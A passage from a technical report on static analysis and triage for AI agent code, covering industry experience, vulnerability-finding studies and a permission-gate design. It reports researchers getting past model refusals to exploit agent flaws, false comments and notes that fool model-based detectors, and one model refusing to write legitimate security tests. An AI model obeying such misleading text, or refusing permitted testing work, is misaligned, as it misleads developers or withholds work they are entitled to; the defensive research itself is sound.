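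Facebook had a similar early experience with Infer, its analyzer for crashes, memory errors and other faults, mainly in mobile apps. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019), the Infer team first ran it overnight on the whole Android app. The team picked 20 to 30 reports and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it, but the developers fixed almost none of them.

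The team next ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its reports as comments in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it joins the main code. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same. When Facebook released Infer to the public in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

The first sample was tiny, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Even if developers had fixed two of 20 reports, the 95% confidence interval would extend only to about 32%. It is harder to say which part of the change was responsible. Facebook's developers said that a report about other code interrupts their current work, and that an old bug may have nothing to do with the person who receives the report. Moving the reports into code review solved both problems, because the reader had just written the faulty code. The result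 is therefore good evidence for reporting in code review, but weaker evidence that timing matters by itself.

Google's survey data have a similar weakness. Developers judged 74% of the errors that broke their builds to be real problems, compared with 21% of errors in code already in the main codebase. Testing and review had probably already caught the worst errors in that code, so the two groups of developers were judging different bugs.

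In its third attempt to use FindBugs, Google posted the warnings as code review comments, but dropped them when it replaced the review tool in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because it reported issues they saw no reason to act on, and personal settings could show two people different warnings for the same code. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of those ran it once.

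### How many false alarms are too many?

Engler and several colleagues turned their research analyzer into a commercial product, Coverity, in 2002, and it had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Bessey, Block and colleagues wrote in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily caused trouble. Customers stopped reading carefully and dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which made them trust the analyzer even less. The company aimed to keep the rate under 20% for its established checks. The order of the reports also mattered, because customers tended to dismiss the product if the first three or so were wrong.

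The 30% figure is a vendor's judgement from many sales visits, without published data. It also can't fully explain why developers ignore some analyzers, since they ignored Infer's overnight list even though it met Coverity's 20% target.

Google counts a report as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses to do nothing about it. This includes correct reports that nobody understands, but not mistaken reports that lead someone to make the code clearer. Google expects checks that stop a program from compiling to have no effective false positives, and allows up to 10% for checks that appear in code review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says its first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers.

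Google enforces the limit through Tricorder, which posts the results of many analyzers as review comments. Each comment has a "Not useful" button, a "Please fix" button for the reviewer and, where the analyzer can suggest a correction, an "Apply fix" button for the author. If N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on each, then

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

Google puts an analyzer on probation when its rate reaches 10% and may switch it off when the rate exceeds 25%. In 2014 the combined rate for all analyzers was typically about 5%.

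This formula leaves out warnings that nobody clicks on. Suppose Tricorder shows 100 warnings, and developers mark four as not useful and click a fix button on 46. The measured rate is 8%, so the analyzer passes. But if developers ignored the other 50 warnings, the effective false-positive rate by Google's definition is 54%. If they fixed all 50 in their own editors without clicking, it is 4%. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that developers do both, and treat the clicks as a measure of how annoyed developers are.

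Even with that uncertainty, analyzers for agents are still far from meeting Google's limit. In the small sample from OpenClaw, 88% of the reports from ClawAudit's rules were wrong.

### Correct reports that developers misread

Some of Coverity's customers rejected correct reports because they misunderstood the programming language. When the analyzer reported code that wrote past the end of an array, one programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end. Bessey and colleagues found that customers usually labeled a report they didn't understand as false rather than looking into it.

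The company could find concurrency errors, such as data races, fairly easily, but for years its product didn't report them because many customers couldn't follow the explanations. Bessey and colleagues say that bugs found with simple analysis are often better to report than those found with sophisticated analysis, because the user has to repeat every step of the reasoning to believe the result.

Google's experience with one check suggests that the wording of a warning matters. The check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, but developers often used other placeholders that similar functions accept. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team changed the message to state that only `%s` works, without changing the analysis.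 However, this is a single check, and fewer complaints don't show that developers fixed more of the flagged calls.

Developers will put up with a difficult report if they need the answer. RacerD, Facebook's analyzer for data races, reports the kind of error that Coverity had given up on, yet developers fixed about half of its reports. The engineers on the Android app's News Feed had asked for the analyzer because they were converting single-threaded code to run in several threads and knew that this would create races. Coverity's salespeople often met customers who felt no such need. One customer, shown a memory error that would crash its program, replied, "Oh, it'll crash. We'll get a call."

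### Whose job is the fix, and how big is it?

Some of Coverity's customers also dismissed bugs by saying that the code belonged to a third party or that its author had left years ago. As a rough rule, companies with fewer than 1,000 reports fixed them all, while companies with more reports recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones. Bessey and colleagues consider it fairly sensible to leave the old bugs alone, since any change to old code that works may break it.

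Years without trouble are a weaker reason to ignore a missing authorization check than to ignore a potential crash. A crash that hasn't happened in five years may never happen, but an attacker who finds a refund tool without a check can use it the same day, even if the tool is five years old.

Managers could also have reasons to prefer fewer reports. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 errors when it upgraded to a newer version of Coverity, which found 3,600. The manager was furious because the improved analyzer seemed to have undone the team's work.

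For some simple checks, the team behind Google's analyzer ran the check on the entire codebase, generated a correction for every existing bug, and sent each correction to the code's owners for approval. The owners eventually approved them all. The team then turned the check into a compiler error so that nobody could add the bug again. In a survey of developers who had received such corrections, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

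These results suggest that an easy fix helps, but Google didn't compare the same warning with and without a suggested correction. The evidence for clear ownership also comes mainly from the experience of the people who built these systems. Both may well matter a lot, but the evidence for them is weaker than for moving reports into code review.

The method also works only for bugs with one obvious correction. The first check Google introduced this way detected calls where the programmer had swapped two arguments, which a program can fix by swapping them back. Google's widely used checks are mostly this simple. As of 2018, none of them followed data from one function into another across the whole codebase, as an analyzer for agents often has to.

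### Analyzers with security engineers behind them

Zoncolan and Pysa, both built at Facebook, are closer to what an agent developer needs. They are taint analyzers that look for security flaws, and security engineers help write and refine their rules.

Zoncolan analyzes Facebook's web code, more than 100 million lines in a language called Hack, in less than 30 minutes. Its designers began with a list of serious past flaws. The language or a safer framework already prevented most of them. The rest involved untrusted data reaching a privileged operation through several functions, a pattern that taint analysis can detect. When a security engineer discovers a new kind of flaw, the team drafts a rule, and the engineer examines the first results before the rule goes into regular use.

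The reports reach people by three routes:

- Every report goes on a list for the whole codebase. Security engineers read it and pass real flaws to the product teams.
- If a rule is precise enough, it also runs on each proposed change, and the security engineer on duty checks the result.
- If a rule is very precise, Zoncolan comments directly on the change, where its author sees the report without waiting for a security engineer.

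By 2019, about a third of the rule categories ran on proposed changes. In six months, that third caught 211 severe flaws, compared with 122 from the list of findings for the whole codebase. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) reports that the analyzer helped find more than 1,100 serious issues in 2018. It sent 46% of them directly to the programmers who wrote the code, and on-call engineers handled another 33%.

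Distefano and colleagues report that people acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports. Acting on a report didn't always mean fixing the bug; for a report on the codebase list, it could mean that a security engineer opened a task for the product team. The researchers also found that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers did. It had about 11 known misses in the categories it was supposed to cover.

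Pysa does similar work for Python, including the code that runs Instagram's servers. Facebook published its results for the first half of 2020, when it reported 330 issues in proposed changes:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant flaw | 49 | 15% |
| Real, but something else reduced the danger | 131 | 40% |
| False alarm | 150 | 45% |

Facebook accepted a tool with 45% false alarms because its security engineers were the main users and wanted to miss as little as possible. By Coverity's rule of thumb, a rate that high should have driven users away. After enough refinement, some of the tool's rules produced only valid reports.

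The list that Zoncolan's security engineers work through is much like the FindBugs dashboard that Google's developers ignored. It covers old code, doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and includes many doubtful reports. But reading it is part of the engineers' job, which suggests that a report's audience matters as much as its timing, although Facebook didn't test the two separately.

A small company has no one assigned to sort reports. Neither Zoncolan nor Pysa has a track record of finding missing authorization checks, and Facebook says Pysa "is not the right tool" to verify that an authorization check comes before a privileged operation.

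### A warning about `issue_refund`

Suppose that an analyzer correctly flags the shop's refund tool. It could print this:

```text
agent.py line 8: CWE-862, missing authorization
```

A developer who sees that `payments.refund` requires the shop's password might well mark the warning as false. The following version would be harder to misread:

```text
issue_refund can pay out money on any order.
The model chooses order_id, because TOOLS lists this function.
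Nothing before payments.refund compares the order's owner
with the current customer.
Does another component check this? If not, who may refund what?
```

The last question is the hardest because the developer may know whether the dispatcher or a gateway performs the check, but whoever runs customer service decides the rule. For example, the rule might let customers refund only their own orders and let staff refund anyone's. A security engineer can explain the danger of leaving the check out, but can't decide the shop's refund policy. If the warning reaches only people who don't know the policy, they may do nothing, and the warning becomes an effective false positive even though it is correct.

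If the dispatcher already checks the order's owner, the warning is unnecessary, but the analyzer may still require the developer to record the check in a policy file or a comment. Sadowski and colleagues saw developers react badly to such requirements. When a data-race analyzer reported a missing annotation in code that was already safe, some developers considered the warning a false positive, although the analyzer's builders didn't.

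Code review is probably the best place for the warning, but it has to appear on the right line. By default, Tricorder shows most results only on lines the developer has changed. If one developer writes `issue_refund` in March for a staff web page that checks permissions, and another adds it to `TOOLS` in June, the June change creates the danger. The line that makes the payment hasn't changed since March, so a warning there would stay hidden. The analyzer should attach the warning to the new entry in `TOOLS`. Facebook's Pysa post describes a similar case. A function builds an unsafe database query but receives only verified user numbers, until an engineer rewrites a caller in another file to make it faster and the function starts to receive raw input.

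Fixing the problem takes more than adding the two-line check, because the check requires the current customer's identity. In the original program, `handle(messages)` receives only the conversation, so the developer has to pass the customer's identity from the login through `handle` to the tool. An automatic fixer might instead let the model supply `customer_id`, which would make the check worthless. The warning is therefore a poor candidate for Google's method of correcting a whole codebase by program, at least until the shop has written down its policy and decided where its tools get the caller's identity.

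### Is finding flaws still the bottleneck?

AI models now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organizations access to the company's strongest models so they can secure their software. Anthropic also uses its Claude models to search open-source projects for flaws and reports the findings to maintainers. These searches differ from rule-based static analysis, and many of the published flaws are memory errors rather than missing checks, but developers receive the reports from both.

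The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are derived from the first two.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6.1% | 12.4% |
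| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed more flaws and a larger share of them, but the number waiting for a fix tripled, partly because many of the reports were recent.

Critics count fewer fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count of 217 from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides 217 by all 37,966 candidate flaws that the models have found, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. But most of those candidates never reached a maintainer, so this rate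 doesn't show how maintainers respond to reports.

Work is piling up at an earlier stage, when candidates are checked. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service, announced in October, lets maintainers request a scan of their own project and sort the results themselves. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without a check by an outside firm.

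The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have published their verdicts on 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, they judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. They therefore rejected 76% of the 25 reports they had assessed, whereas the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. These rates aren't directly comparable, because curl is one project and the firms reviewed a different set of findings. The firms' figure also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, many of which Google would count as effective false positives.

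Severity ratings cause similar disagreements. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources, and such flaws must now be reported publicly.

Cornelißen's own organization, which also uses AI to search open-source software, had better results with a smaller project. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The organization checks every finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce, which limits how many it can send. These results are self-reported and come from different projects and far fewer reports, so they can't prove that the checking made the difference, but they fit the older experience at Google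 and Facebook.

AI could also write the fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known attack route and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs succeeded. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile guards that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Both companies have since released stronger models, so current results may be better.

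Finding missing authorization checks in agents is still part of the problem. Even with ClawAudit's extra rules, neither CodeQL nor Semgrep found more than half of OpenClaw's missing-authorization advisories. A model could probably write the shop's two-line check correctly if someone gave it the refund rule and the source of the customer's identity. Better analyzers would find many more tools that lack checks, and developers would have to supply the authorization rule and the source of the user's identity for each one.

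## Can test runs and language models remove the false alarms?

Sorting the 3,473 Semgrep reports on OpenClaw by hand would take one person more than 14 weeks at ten minutes per report. Two methods can automate much of this work. A program can run the suspect tool and check whether the dangerous action happens, or a language model can read the code behind each report and judge whether the report is right.

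### Running the tool and watching what happens

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis with test runs of MCP servers. It first uses CodeQL to find paths from a tool's parameters to shell commands, outgoing web requests and file operations. Each path includes a file and line but not the tool's name, so a second set of queries finds the function that contains the start of the path and matches it to a tool.

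The system then starts the server, attaches monitors to the dangerous functions, and connects an agent. A language model writes requests that should lead the agent to call the suspect tool with a test value. After each round, a model gives the request two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the test value got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the system rewords the request. If the tool was right but the value didn't reach the dangerous function, the system changes the value. For the shop's `run_report`, a suitable value would be harmless text that leaves a visible trace if the shell treats it as a command.

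VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, each with an observed effect. By the time of publication, 67 had CVE identifiers. The researchers also tested it on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| Scanner | How it works | Flawed servers detected, out of 130 | False alarms, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | reads the code, then runs the server | 120 | 0 |
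| MCPSafetyScanner | runs the server without reading the code | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | judges tool descriptions and settings | 35 | 32 |

The recall of 92% (120/130) is inflated, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 flawed servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't model, such as SQL injection. None of the 67 servers has a flaw of those kinds, so all ten misses should be among the other 63. Recall on those is 84% (53/63), with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 91%, which is still good. Neither rival in the table traces data through the code, so the table doesn't show how VIPER-MCP compares with an analyzer that does, such as MCP-BiFlow.

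VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms because it reports a flaw only after a test value has reached the dangerous function. With 130 servers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8%. Some confirmed flaws may be harmless in practice, because the test runs the server without any approval step or gateway its users have added.

### AgentFuzz and the flaws it missed

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) had earlier applied the same approach to whole agents. Its system, AgentFuzz, found 828 places in 20 popular open-source agents where the code performs a sensitive operation, and tested each for up to five minutes. If a condition in the code kept a test from reaching the operation, AgentFuzz worked out what the argument had to contain to satisfy that condition. It reported 34 flaws, all of them real, in 14 of the agents.

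LLMSmith, which follows call chains without tracking data, found ten of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms, a precision of 2.9%. It had done far better on agent frameworks, many of which were built to run model-written code, but an ordinary agent has many sensitive operations that no outsider can influence.

AgentFuzz's published recall is 97%, but this counts only 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. The researchers also read the code at 83 randomly chosen places that AgentFuzz had classified as safe, which gives a better estimate. One place had a real flaw, where the agent stored the harmful text and used it only in a later exchange. If the same share of all 794 such places were flawed, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, and its recall would be about 78%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single flaw, and recall could be as low as 40%.

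### A refusal is not a guard

In both systems, a test can fail because the model refuses the request. Of the 34 flaws AgentFuzz found, 14 were exploitable only after the researchers got past the model's refusal or the developer's instructions to it. The developers of one agent, TaskWeaver, had told the model to reject requests that posed a security risk. Such an instruction makes an attack less likely to succeed, but nothing in the code stops the action once the model initiates it.

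VIPER-MCP's results depended heavily on which model wrote and scored the tests. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, the system triggered flaws on 83 to 88 of the 130 flawed servers, depending on which model acted as the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered them on two at most, because Haiku mostly refused to write the tests. When Haiku was the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the tests, the system still triggered flaws on 83 servers. A developer who used Haiku for both jobs would have found almost no flaws, even though all 130 servers had them.

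A tester can avoid the problem by calling the tool's function directly. This test for the shop uses fake order and payment systems:

```python
def test_refund_on_another_customers_order():
    session.customer_id = "anna"
    order_id = orders.create(owner="ben", total=40)
    issue_refund(order_id, 40)
    assert payments.refunds == []
```

The original `issue_refund` fails the test because it pays the refund, and the repaired version passes. The version that logs the failed check and pays anyway also fails. So does the version that fills in the order's owner from the current session, a pattern that a language model had overlooked in a real program. A single run exposes a check that always passes, even if the check looks convincing in the code.

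The version with the `goodwill` option passes the test, although the model can skip the ownership check by setting `goodwill` to true. The test leaves that argument at its default, so it never takes the unsafe path. A test run can reveal flaws only on the inputs it tries. An analyzer that checks for dominance would catch this version because it examines both branches.

The test also needs someone to supply the rule that Anna may not refund Ben's order. VIPER-MCP needs no such rule for `run_report`, because running outside text as a command is wrong whoever sent it. A refund is wrong only for certain callers, so the test needs two customers. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are meant to be powerful, such as a general shell. They also exclude authentication and logic flaws, so none of the 106 flaws is of the kind in `issue_refund`.

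### Letting a model choose the sources and sinks

The other approach has a language model read the code. *LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes IRIS, an early system of this kind. CodeQL first lists the external functions that a Java program calls and the parameters of the program's own public functions. A language model labels the likely sources and sinks among them, and CodeQL searches for paths from sources to sinks. The model then reads each path and dismisses those it classifies as harmless.

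IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of 120 known flaws, while CodeQL with its standard lists of sources and sinks found 27. The model's source and sink labels both mattered. The count fell from 55 to 36 when CodeQL's sinks replaced the model's, and to 24 when CodeQL's sources replaced the model's.

IRIS's average precision was about 15%, compared with 10% for CodeQL. This measure counts a path as correct only if it passes through code that the developers changed to fix the known flaw, so any other real flaw counts as a false alarm. The researchers read 50 random reports and judged that 27 described something an attacker might use. The language model's final reading improved precision with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model, but lowered it with the smaller models.

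IRIS could help the shop identify `payments.refund` as a sink, since it is on no standard list but a model could probably infer from its name that it moves money. However, IRIS doesn't ask the model to identify sanitizers or guards, so CodeQL would report both the faulty and the repaired tool, and only the model's final reading could distinguish them. *vEcho* (2026), which presents a rival system, objects that this reading is confined to the path CodeQL supplies. The model would probably see the shop's ownership check, which is beside the payment, but it might not see a check in the dispatcher.

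*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. Its analyzer, PySeType, steps through a Python web application and has a model describe what each value means, such as "file path from user". PySeType reports an operation if the description doesn't fit what the operation needs. This let it recognize that `to_markdown`, an uncommon library function not covered by CodeQL's rules, reads a file.

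On 80 known flaws and their repaired versions, PySeType's precision and recall were both 87%, while CodeQL's were 67% and 39%. On 103 popular projects, 15 of PySeType's 33 reports were serious flaws and two were minor, so its precision fell to 52%. None of the 15 serious flaws was a missing authorization check, and CodeQL also detected nine of them. PySeType used a fairly small open model, Qwen3 32B, so a stronger model might do better.

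### Sorting 433 alarms at Tencent

The best evidence on triage comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 reports from the company's analyzer that its developers had already sorted by hand. Only 105 were real bugs, a precision of 24%. The reports covered three kinds of fault: using a missing object, reading outside an array, and dividing by zero.

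Simply asking a model whether each report was right barely helped. LLM4PFA did much better. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along the reported path, then has a model work out whether they can all hold at once. The last column below is calculated from the published recall.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | Real bugs dismissed, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
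| No triage | none | 24% | 100% | 0 |
| Plain question | Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 83% | about 18 |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 93% | 75% | about 26 |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen-3-Coder | 93% | 79% | about 22 |
| LLM4PFA | DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 86% | about 15 |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 88% | about 13 |

These results may be somewhat too favorable, because Du and colleagues left out reports with missing code or an uncertain verdict. With those reports included, they put the analyzer's false-alarm rate above 90%.

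How much triage helps depends on the precision of the original list. If p is that precision, r the share of real problems the model keeps, and d the share of false alarms it dismisses, the precision afterwards is

p′ = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA kept 88% of the correct reports (r) and dismissed 94% of the false alarms (d). If these rates also held for the Semgrep reports on OpenClaw, and 12% of those reports were correct, as in the small sample, precision would rise from 12% to about 67%. The list would shrink from 3,473 reports to about 550, of which about 367 would be correct. The model would also wrongly dismiss about 50 correct reports. Checking all 3,473 reports would cost about $417 at Tencent's cost of 12 cents per report.

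Nobody has shown that the rates carry over to authorization. The conditions that determine whether a divisor can be zero are mostly in the code, but whether a customer may refund an order depends on the shop's policy. A model that reads the unguarded `issue_refund` could dismiss a correct report on the reasonable assumption that only staff can use the tool.

### Do rules still add anything beside a strong model?

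FLINT's test on vulnerable and repaired web endpoints is the most direct comparison on authorization. Two general coding agents told the versions apart more often than FLINT did, while the standard rules of Semgrep and CodeQL could hardly do so. On this evidence, standard rules add very little to a good model's verdict on a particular endpoint. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on missing authorization, and those models would probably widen the lead.

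Earlier models were less reliable at reading program structure. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (Su and McMillan, 2025) found that models of the GPT-4o generation did poorly at producing call graphs and data-flow graphs. More recently, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) checked 337 statements about program structure that a DeepSeek model made while working through short Python programs, and found no errors.

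Liu and Gao also tested whether correct notes from a static analyzer help a model judge C and C++ functions. The notes listed each risky operation and the checks that protect it, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which could be chance. At Tencent, adding static analysis raised precision from 26% to 83% with the same model. The results probably differ because Liu and Gao showed the model one function at a time, so the notes added little to what was already in the code. Tencent's reports came from a very large program, where much of the difficulty is finding the relevant conditions.

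Rules therefore seem most useful for deciding what the model should read. An analyzer that recovers the tool registry can give the model every tool in turn, while a model that explores a large repository by itself may never open the right file. Vulnhuntr lets the model choose which code to request. In one of PySeType's comparisons, it first flagged two functions, then examined only the harmless one and judged both safe. In another, it reported a flaw in a nonexistent function with a confidence of nine out of ten.

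### Notes and comments that mislead the judge

A model that triages reports is also given what the analyzer and the programmer wrote about the code, some of which may be false. Liu and Gao measured the effect of false statements using pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. For some vulnerable functions, they replaced the analyzer's correct note with a false one stating that the missing check was present and giving its line number. For some repaired functions, the false note stated that an existing check was missing.

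False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with correct notes, but only 64% with false assurances. Detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised the same DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it searched for the check reported missing and found it.

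This is a serious weakness for authorization, because analyzers often wrongly report that a tool is guarded. *kiff-scan*, for example, counts any function named `authorize` as a guard, even one that always returns true. If the model is told that a guard is present, it may not open the function to check.

Comments in the code can have the same effect. In one study that Liu and Gao review, false safety claims in comments got vulnerable code past model-based detectors. Another found no significant effect on frontier models in 100 samples. In a third, misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers.

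Telling the model to be sceptical is not a reliable defence. The best such instruction in Liu and Gao's first experiment failed when they retested it on new functions. A better defence was to have the model check each of the analyzer's claims against the code in a separate call, then show it which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs, one model recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy under false assurances this way. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

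A team can also remove comments before the model reads the code. This stops an attacker from misleading the model with a reassuring comment, but it may remove the only statement of the policy, such as a note that a tool is for staff. The shop could keep its policy in a separate file that outsiders can't change and give that to the model instead.

### Verdicts that change, and flaws that the model dismisses

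A language model can give different answers about nearly identical code. In one application, PySeType reported only four of five similar SQL injection flaws, whereas an ordinary rule would have treated all five alike. PySeType missed the fifth because the model labeled the database call there harmless, although it had labeled the same call dangerous elsewhere.

The usual remedy is to ask the model several times and take the majority verdict. If a model is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 94% of the time. But Du and colleagues already used a majority of three, and LLM4PFA still dismissed 12 to 25% of the real bugs. So most of those errors are probably consistent misjudgements, which more votes won't correct.

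Every real flaw that triage dismisses also lowers the recall of the whole process. CodeQL's recall on the later OpenClaw advisories was 75.1% with ClawAudit's rules. If triage kept 88% of the correct reports, recall after triage would be 0.751 × 0.88, or about 66%.

People dismiss real flaws too, especially when they face thousands of reports. A team can also miss fewer flaws by giving dismissed reports a lower priority instead of closing them. For tools that move money or delete data, it could require every run to agree before dismissing a report, and have a person read a random sample of the dismissals. Similarly, at Tencent a second person already checks each report that the first human reviewer has marked as false.

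*With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025) tested several models from OpenAI and other developers on Semgrep's reports for Java programs. Some of the models made the results less accurate than Semgrep's alone, but each new model did better than the last, which gives some reason to expect improvement.

### Cost per repository

Cost is the weakest of the objections. The figures below come from different programs, models and machines, so they give only a rough idea.

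| System | Unit | Average time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, in PySeType's tests | one project | 15 to 17 seconds | none |
| LLM4PFA | one report | 13 to 58 seconds | $0.0025 to $0.12 |
| VIPER-MCP | one server | 15 minutes | not given |
| PySeType | one popular project | 54 minutes | $0.23 |
| AgentFuzz | one agent | 3.5 hours | at most $6.90 |

For a single company, all of these are cheap compared with a developer's time. Testing 20 agents with AgentFuzz cost at most $138, or about $4 for each flaw it found. Large scans, however, take a lot of machine time. At 15 minutes per server, VIPER-MCP's scan of 39,884 repositories would take one machine about 428 days, or roughly 97 hours for each confirmed flaw.

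Preparing a test can take more work than running it. AgentFuzz required manually adding monitoring to each agent, and VIPER-MCP can't test a server that depends on an outside service it can't reach. To test `issue_refund`, someone first has to build a fake payment system.

### Letting the model suspect and the run confirm

Language models and test runs can make up for each other's weaknesses, so several systems use both. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), language models mark suspicious points in a program, and automated tests try to trigger a fault there. The system detected 36 of 40 known flaws in a benchmark. It also found 41 new flaws in 19 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of the new flaws and fixed 23 by the time of publication. Maintainers have good reason to prefer reports that come with a demonstration, because thousands of reports are already waiting for fixes.

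Test runs can also improve an analyzer's rules. *ARQ* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises an existing CodeQL query for C and C++. The system runs small programs written for this purpose to confirm how they behave, then tests each revision of the query on them. The faulty and repaired versions of `issue_refund` could test an authorization rule in the same way, since a good rule must report the faulty version and accept the repaired one.

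An analyzer could list the tools that the shop's agent can call, and a language model could read each one and draft tests for the checks that seem to be missing. The developer would still have to confirm the rule behind each test. If a test were based on the wrong assumption that customers may get refunds for gifts they received, it would accept those refunds and pass.

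## How can agent code be built so that a missing guard shows?

Most agents are hard to analyze because a payment call can be in one file, its guard in another, and the link between them in a table that the program fills at run time. A developer can avoid this by putting every payment call, and the check that precedes it, in a single file. A scanner then only has to report payment calls in any other file, without having to recognize guards.

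### Complete mediation

This layout follows a principle that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls complete mediation, which means that a system should check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. The paper also advises designers to be sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. An MCP server that logs in once and lets every caller use that login follows neither principle.

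Two more of their principles suit agents well. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule usually shuts out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective code small enough for people to read line by line, because normal use doesn't reveal unwanted ways in.

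### The shop's agent behind a gate

A permission gate can apply all three principles to tool calls. Here is the shop's agent rebuilt around one, again without the schemas and error handling:

```python
# gate.py: the only file that may use payments, secrets or subprocess
import subprocess
from shop import orders, payments, secrets, tickets

_bank = payments.connect(secrets.read("payment-key"))
_tools = {}

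def owns_ticket(user, ticket_id):
    return tickets.get(ticket_id).owner == user.id

def may_refund(user, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    return order.owner == user.id and not order.refunded and 0 < amount <= order.total

def is_staff(user, period):
    return user.is_staff

RULES = {"read": owns_ticket, "pay": may_refund, "run": is_staff}

def tool(effect):
    rule = RULES[effect]
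    def register(function):
        _tools[function.__name__] = (rule, function)
    return register

@tool("read")
def read_ticket(ticket_id):
    return tickets.get(ticket_id).text

@tool("pay")
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    _bank.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"

@tool("run")
def run_report(period):
    command = ["sales-report", "--period", period]
    return subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True).stdout

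def call(user, name, arguments):
    if name not in _tools:
        return "refused"
    rule, function = _tools[name]
    if not rule(user, **arguments):
        return "refused"
    return function(**arguments)
```

Each tool declares its effect, and the effect determines which rule applies. If a developer declares an effect that has no rule, the program stops with an error when it starts. If a developer forgets the declaration, the function never enters `_tools`, and `call` refuses it. `register` deliberately returns nothing, so the name `issue_refund` no longer refers to the function and other files can't call it directly. (`run_report` now starts its program without a shell, so a semicolon in `period` has no special meaning.)

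The loop in `agent.py` reaches the tools through one line:

```python
result = gate.call(user, reply.tool_name, json.loads(reply.arguments))
```

The value of `user` comes from the customer's login, not from the model.

### A rule short enough to trust

The scanner now needs only this rule:

```text
in every file except gate.py, report
    any mention of payments, secrets or subprocess
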